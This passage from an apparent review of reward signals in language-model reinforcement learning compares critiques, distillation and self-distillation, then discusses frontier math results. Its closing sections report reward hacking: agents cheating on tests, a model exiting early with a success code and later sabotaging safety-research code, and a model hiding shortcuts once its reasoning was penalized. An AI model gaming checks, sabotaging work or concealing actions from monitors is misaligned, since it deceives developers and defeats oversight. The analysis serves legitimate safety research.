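| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

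On LitBench, a story-writing test, GRPO raised the average score from 4.2 to 6.8 out of 10, and the two new methods raised it to 8.8 and 8.4. GRPO with two attempts is the fairer baseline, because the model also generated revisions and used the critiques. On two of the three puzzles, it did no better than GRPO with one attempt. The model had learned to use critiques, but this didn't improve its answers without them. In Shortest Path, the model trained with ordinary GRPO got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid.

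The gains on the puzzles are too large to dismiss, but the methods being compared received very different amounts of information. The judge, Qwen3-235B, is almost 30 times the size of the learner, and one published critique for Shortest Path lists every square on the correct route. When Song and colleagues told the model only whether its answer was right, instead of giving it a critique, learning from revisions worked much less well, so the second attempt alone doesn't explain the gains. No baseline was trained on the judge's own solutions. That would have helped separate the benefit of critiques from the benefit of a strong teacher.

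Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, train a verifier about the same size as the model that solves the problems, instead of using a stronger judge. They reward the verifier only when its overall verdict on a solution is right. If the verifier rejects a failed solution and marks step 4 as the first mistake, the solver restarts from each of the first four steps. When it restarts from step 4, its prompt includes the verifier's explanation of the error. The solver's reward depends only on whether its new final answers are correct.

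The natural comparison is with TANGO, an earlier method that also trains a verifier but turns its step judgments into numerical rewards. The two verifiers were about equally accurate throughout training. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was:

| Starting model | Before | GRPO | TANGO (numerical step rewards) | STRIDE (critiques and restarts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 37.0% | 46.1% | 51.1% |
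| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.5% | 32.3% | 33.5% | 36.0% |

This comes closer to an equal-information test than the experiment with the large judge, but it still has weaknesses. The GRPO runs didn't include the computation needed to train a verifier, and Zhang and colleagues took the Qwen baseline figures from the TANGO paper. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises a model's score on that benchmark by 3.3 points.

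STRIDE's gain also has two parts. On MATH-500, GRPO scored 74.6%. Restarting attempts from several steps raised this to 79.1%, and adding critiques raised it to 84.6%, so nearly half of the improvement came from the restarts. Adding numerical step rewards to the full method lowered the score to 82.6%, perhaps because those rewards sometimes conflicted with the final check.

The quality of the critiques depends on the verifier. Judged by GPT-5, the verifier located errors correctly only 8% of the time at the start of training and 68% by the end. When Zhang and colleagues left the verifier untrained, the solver reached 75.2%, barely above GRPO. Bad critiques wasted computation but did little other harm, because an attempt that followed one and failed earned no reward.

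In some settings, critiques mostly speed up training. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, trained a small model to write prompts for a larger one with fixed weights. Adding critiques to the numerical reward made training converge up to 2.4 times as fast but improved final performance only modestly.

### Probabilities from another model

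*On-policy distillation* provides feedback on every token. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model reads it and calculates its own probabilities for the next token at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In the usual version, each possible token $v$ has its own advantage,

$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{q(v \mid \text{text so far})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid \text{text so far})},$$

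where $q$ is the teacher's probability. If the student gives a word a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −2.1. A word with the probabilities reversed gets +2.1, even if the student didn't write it. An outcome reward can't do this. The loss doesn't include any mark for the final answer, so the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports matching the results of reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this by counting arithmetic operations. GRPO takes about 10 operations per generated token for each parameter of the student, and distillation adds 2 for each parameter of the teacher. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, distillation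 therefore takes 2.6 times as many operations per token.

When the teacher was a separately trained, usually larger Qwen3 model, GRPO generally reached higher accuracy for the same amount of computing. In one programming test, GRPO reached 46.4%, while distillation peaked at 36.7% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 28.7% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Both distillation runs used more than 70 times as much computing as GRPO had needed. The student models also wrote longer and longer answers until they hit the length limit, which increased the computing further.

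Liu and colleagues then chose problems that should have favored distillation. The student had failed all 32 attempts at each one, and the teacher solved them more than 60% of the time. GRPO still ended ahead on problems of this kind. It probably found some successes, since a student that fails 32 times may succeed on a later attempt. Distillation won on single-domain mathematics when the student made only one attempt per prompt instead of eight, but that advantage disappeared on programming and in mixed training.

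The best teacher was a copy of the student that had already trained with GRPO. On mathematics, distillation brought the base model to that copy's accuracy with one sixth of the computing that GRPO had used, or one fiftieth with one attempt per prompt. These figures exclude the computing used to train the teacher, so distilling a single specialist saves nothing overall. They suggest that the outcome reward had slowed this learning without preventing it, since GRPO had produced the same improvement from pass-or-fail marks.

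Distillation reduces total computing when a developer wants to combine skills. Liu and colleagues trained one specialist model on mathematics and another on programming, then distilled both into a single student. Even counting the specialists' training, this approach matched the accuracy of GRPO on the mixed data with 42% less computing. The student's final accuracy was higher than any GRPO reached on the mixed data within the budget tested.

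Needing a better teacher is a more basic limitation, because the developer of the strongest model may not have one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes using a teacher that may be weaker than the student. The student learns from how reinforcement learning changed the teacher, so the method requires copies of the teacher from before and after that training.

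### The same model as teacher and student

In self-distillation, the teacher is the student with extra information in its prompt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) applies this to programming with a method called SDPO. The model writes a program, and the test system returns an error message. The same model then recomputes the probability of each token in its program with the error message in the prompt, along with a successful program from the same group of attempts if there is one. The change in each token's probability becomes that token's advantage.

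In one example, the task is to write a function that returns the numbers up to $n$. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If this feedback lowers the probability of the plus sign from 0.9 to 0.1, the plus sign's advantage is $\log(0.1/0.9) = -2.2$, while the parts of the program that the feedback doesn't affect have advantages near zero. Rereading an answer is much faster than writing a new one, so this step adds little time.

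On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Hübotter and colleagues also tested a version that averaged SDPO's advantages over each program, so that every token in it got the same value, as in GRPO. This version scored between GRPO and full SDPO, which suggests that the feedback's content and its token-level detail both helped.

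But the evaluation used the same problems as the training, with additional test cases. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment after setting half of the problems aside. The changes in accuracy after 200 training steps, in percentage points, were:

| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
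|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO had taught the models to solve the training problems without making them better at programming in general. It did lead early in training, and the original comparison stopped at 80 steps. On the Qwen models, GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps, even on the training problems.

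Science questions allow a comparison of SDPO and GRPO with equal information, because SDPO uses only correct answers from the model's own group of attempts on these questions. After training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B scored 78% on new chemistry questions with SDPO and 69% with GRPO. However, chemistry training with SDPO lowered its physics score from 59% to 47%, while with GRPO the score was 60%. With SDPO, training on biology, materials science or physics also lowered the average score outside the training subject.

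Adhinarta and colleagues offer a theoretical account of what goes wrong. For a single prompt with a pass-or-fail reward, the best teacher is the policy that maximizes reward under a KL penalty. They prove that distilling from this teacher moves the student in the same direction as the policy gradient. Token-level feedback from such a teacher would produce the same improvement with less noise. But a model that has only been given an error message or a solution may not be such a teacher. In tests on Qwen3 models, self-distillation updates often pointed away from the direction that would have raised reward on new problems.

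One reason is *leakage*, where a teacher that has been given the answer can go straight to a number that the student has no access to. According to *DemoPSD* (2026), the student may then learn such cues instead of how to reason. A teacher that has the solution also has little need to write "wait" or check its work, so the student learns to check less. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) cites several findings that this can harm models trained to reason at length.

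More information in the teacher's prompt is not always better. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), finds that full solutions can harm reasoning models, while critiques matched to the student's errors help. It also counts error messages from running code as helpful, but bases this on SDPO's original results. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested such feedback on a 120-billion-parameter model that wrote code for graphics processors. Self-distillation succeeded 26.3% of the time with the feedback and 30.4% without it. The three runs with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6%, so the test shows no visible benefit but does not establish harm.

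### Problems that the model almost never solves

Richer feedback can help most before a model's first success on a problem. STRIDE's restarts succeeded 6.8% of the time on problems that the solver had always failed, which gave the model some successes to learn from. Those attempts began from chosen steps and some included critiques, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model could later solve the same problems alone.

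Hübotter and colleagues tested more directly how well a model can reach its first success, by training on one programming problem at a time until the model solved it. Memorizing the problem is harmless here because the only aim is to solve it once. They used nine problems, each of which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 36% for keeping the feedback in a long conversation without changing the weights.

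The conversation is the fairer control because it used the same kind of feedback, although it dropped the oldest messages once it reached the model's length limit. Nine problems are too few for a precise estimate, and the team kept only problems that at least one of the three methods had solved. On most of the hard problems tested, the model still failed every new attempt when its prompt included the feedback from one earlier failure. The model needed many small updates to reach a solution. For one problem, SDPO found a solution after 321 attempts, while the other two methods found none in 2,750.

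## Observations of frontier systems trained with reinforcement

Most controlled comparisons of reward signals use small open models. The strongest systems of late 2026 are closed, and their developers publish results far more readily than training details, so it is hard to attribute these systems' abilities to the reward signal.

### New results in mathematics

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. On October 6 the company released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the corrections so far. A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Anthropic and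 Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), so such advances don't depend on one company's methods.

These results are strong evidence against a low ceiling. A model can't copy a proof that nobody has written, nor can it guess one as it might guess a three-digit competition answer in thousands of attempts. Forgotten solutions in the literature can't explain hundreds of results, and one could hardly exist for a problem as famous as the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, which the same OpenAI model solved in September. "Open" problems do sometimes have such solutions, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls a backlash in October 2025 over breakthroughs that OpenAI staff had credited to GPT-5. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a benchmark of unsolved problems, had already called such results an "existence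 proof" in July.

These proofs don't settle the dispute over pass@k, because nobody has published how often the base models solve the same problems without reinforcement training. But if a base model would find one of these proofs only once in a million three-hour attempts, the ability is new for practical purposes.

### What developers disclose about training

OpenAI began training the model on August 28, and by September 21 it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The October announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, came with ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing it used and statistics on the problems it attempted, but did not describe the rewards. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed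 model* (2026) reports that researchers object to this secrecy.

eWeek reports that OpenAI credited an earlier result, the May 2026 disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, to a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or built to search through proof strategies. A specialized proof-search system is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result. The model may still have learned from mathematical rewards, since general-purpose training can include many problems with checkable answers.

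Outside evaluators can see more evidence than the public, but they can't always publish it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have settled the question.

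The model may also have learned from rubrics, critiques, a teacher's token probabilities or better pretraining data, so its mathematical ability can't be credited to pass-or-fail rewards in particular. The results show that whatever signals OpenAI used didn't prevent this level of ability, but they don't show that a weaker signal would have been enough or that a richer one was necessary.

### Training and computing at use time

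A model's score also depends on how much computing it gets when it answers. According to TechSpot, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, which means it solved or made some progress on roughly 9% of them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so the 9% is fairly close to a pass@1 figure, if "pass" includes partial progress.

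Judging a model's reliability requires knowing how often it fails as well as how often it succeeds. OpenAI said that each of the ten results it published in August cost less than $2,000, but the programmer Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't revealed how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Solving ten problems out of ten would suggest a very reliable model, while solving ten out of 10,000 would reflect the size of the budget more than the model's reliability.

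A single attempt can still involve a lot of trial and error. The average result in October used about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, which is enough to try many approaches and abandon most of them. This ability comes partly from training, because a model has to learn how to use that time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, learned to write much longer answers from a reward for correctness and format. The contributions of training and of computing at use time therefore can't simply be added together.

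The Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence about what training achieved. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, which is about 880,000 agent-hours if they all ran throughout. The result shows what a very large search with this model can do, but not how likely one agent would have been to succeed.

Making many attempts at a problem helps only if someone can recognize the successful one. A computer can pick out a correct proof if the proofs are written in Lean, but otherwise an expert may have to read hundreds of plausible arguments. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By October, about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project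 (November 2026), a blog on computer-checked mathematics.

A reliable checker supplies rewards during training and selects among a system's attempts afterwards. This selection alone could make the system do better on checkable tasks, even if training had improved it equally on all tasks.

### Checkable and uncheckable work

Many people expect reward-trained systems to be strongest where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, makes the usual argument that reinforcement learning has driven progress in mathematics and programming but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

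METR's own measurements partly support this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

The results were much worse on two tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This improvement suggests that models can learn such tasks even without an automatic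 check.

The comparison is also uneven because a programming task has a fixed standard that someone has already met, while a new test is useful only if experts at a leading evaluator would want to run it. Many human proposals would also fail the second standard. When success is hard to score, researchers have as much trouble measuring progress as developers have rewarding it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

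OpenAI's data on its own researchers' work fit the simple version of the claim less well. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that, without human help, agents finished 79% of the tasks staff gave them in monitoring training runs and 25% of those in writing the code that serves models to users. Yet serving code is fairly easy to check, because a computer can run it, compare its outputs with the correct ones and time it, whereas monitoring a run takes some judgment about whether an odd curve matters. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the weak area as core software engineering, which is where automatic tests are most common.

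Task length is a possible explanation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling a task's length multiplied the success rate by about 0.76. At that rate, going from 79% to 25% takes a little over four doublings, so length alone would explain the gap only if serving tasks were about 18 times as long as monitoring tasks. That's possible, since checking on a run can be quick, but length probably explains only part of the difference.

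Real work also comes with unclear instructions and depends on knowledge of a company's systems. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that METR's benchmark trend would suggest. The benchmark-based length is 33 times the internal length at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. Naam had to estimate the benchmark figures from a general index of model ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But such a large gap is hard to attribute to missing checks alone, because much of the internal work is programming, which can often be checked automatically.

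The newsletter Understanding AI points out that benchmarks like METR's use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. These properties usually occur together, so a model that does well on such tasks may be benefiting from any of them. Programming and mathematics also benefit from pretraining data, which contain an enormous number of worked solutions in both fields but few records of how a scientist decided which idea to drop. In addition, an agent can run its program, see an error and fix it, but it gets no such feedback on a philosophical argument.

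The evidence therefore supports a performance gap between checkable tasks and tasks that require judgment, but it doesn't show how much of that gap comes from the reward. A direct test would give two copies of one base model the same amount of training, one on expert scores and the other on automatically checked problems, and compare them on the same judgment tasks. If expert scores closed most of the gap, the earlier weakness on judgment tasks would have come from a shortage of suitable rewards rather than a limit on what a single score can teach.

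### Cheating that earns full marks

An automatic check can also give full marks to behavior that the developer didn't want. Gray Swan, a security startup, published measurements of this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). It ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated on the task:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
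| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These rates don't show why the models cheated. A model could have learned to cheat from rewards, picked it up from human text or misunderstood the rules. But all five models probably learned to program partly from automatic tests. If so, the form of the reward can't explain why the rates range from under 1% to over 60%, or why two Google models differ nearly eightfold. The differences are more likely due to how easily each developer's tests could be fooled and what other training the models had.

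Reward training can teach a model to cheat, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to make the program exit early with the code that normally signals success, so it passed the tests without solving the problem.

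The fault was in the content of the reward. A pass-or-fail check that also confirmed that the tests had run to the end would have rejected this trick, with no change to the reward's form. Scoring each test separately wouldn't have helped if the same trick could fake every score.

A simple calculation shows why cheating is most tempting on hard problems. Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability $p$, and a cheating attempt passes unless the checker catches it, which happens with probability $d$. With rewards of 0 and 1, cheating pays better whenever

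$$1 - d > p.$$

If honest attempts at a problem pass 30% of the time, the checker has to catch more than 70% of cheats for honest attempts to get a higher average reward than cheating. If honest attempts pass only 1% of the time, it has to catch more than 99%. The checker therefore has to be most reliable on the hardest problems, which are also the ones from which a model has the most to learn.

Changing the form of the reward can make up for some of this weakness. If a caught cheat scores −9 instead of 0, cheating averages $1 - 10d$. For $p = 0.01$, honesty scores higher once the checker catches about 10% of cheats. But the penalty also applies to honest attempts that the checker wrongly flags. If it flags even 1% of them, an honest attempt averages about −0.08, which is worse than the 0 a model gets for submitting nothing.

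Once the Anthropic model had learned to cheat on the programming tasks, it also did worse on tests of behavior that the training hadn't targeted. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of trials. MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with a prompt that said cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%.

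The reward was the same with either prompt, so the score alone didn't determine what the model learned. A policy of cheating only on these tests earns the same reward during training as a policy of cheating wherever possible, just as several correct answers can earn the same reward. Scoring the programs in more detail wouldn't change this. Training would need to include situations in which the two policies behave differently, and a way to score which behavior is better.

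### A penalty on written reasoning

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly much less often, but took many more without mentioning them.

The incentives explain the result. Suppose a shortcut always passes the final check, an honest attempt passes with probability $p$, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is $c$:

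| Behavior | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | $1 - c$ |
| Takes the shortcut silently | $1$ |
| Solves the problem honestly | $p$ |

Any penalty on shortcuts that a model discloses in its written reasoning makes a hidden shortcut earn more reward than a disclosed one, but no such penalty, however large, makes behaving honestly earn more than a hidden shortcut. Outcome rewards already provide little incentive for informative reasoning when the answer doesn't depend on it, and this penalty added an incentive to leave things out.

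This fault was again one of content, because the penalty was for describing the shortcut, not for taking it. A penalty of the same form could have worked if it had depended on what the model did, such as which files it changed or whether its program computed the answer. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. That policy keeps the reasoning useful for finding shortcuts, but the developer then has to detect them in the rest of the attempt, which is harder. If a shortcut leaves no trace there, a score based on that part of the attempt can't discourage it, whether the score is one number or a separate mark for every step.
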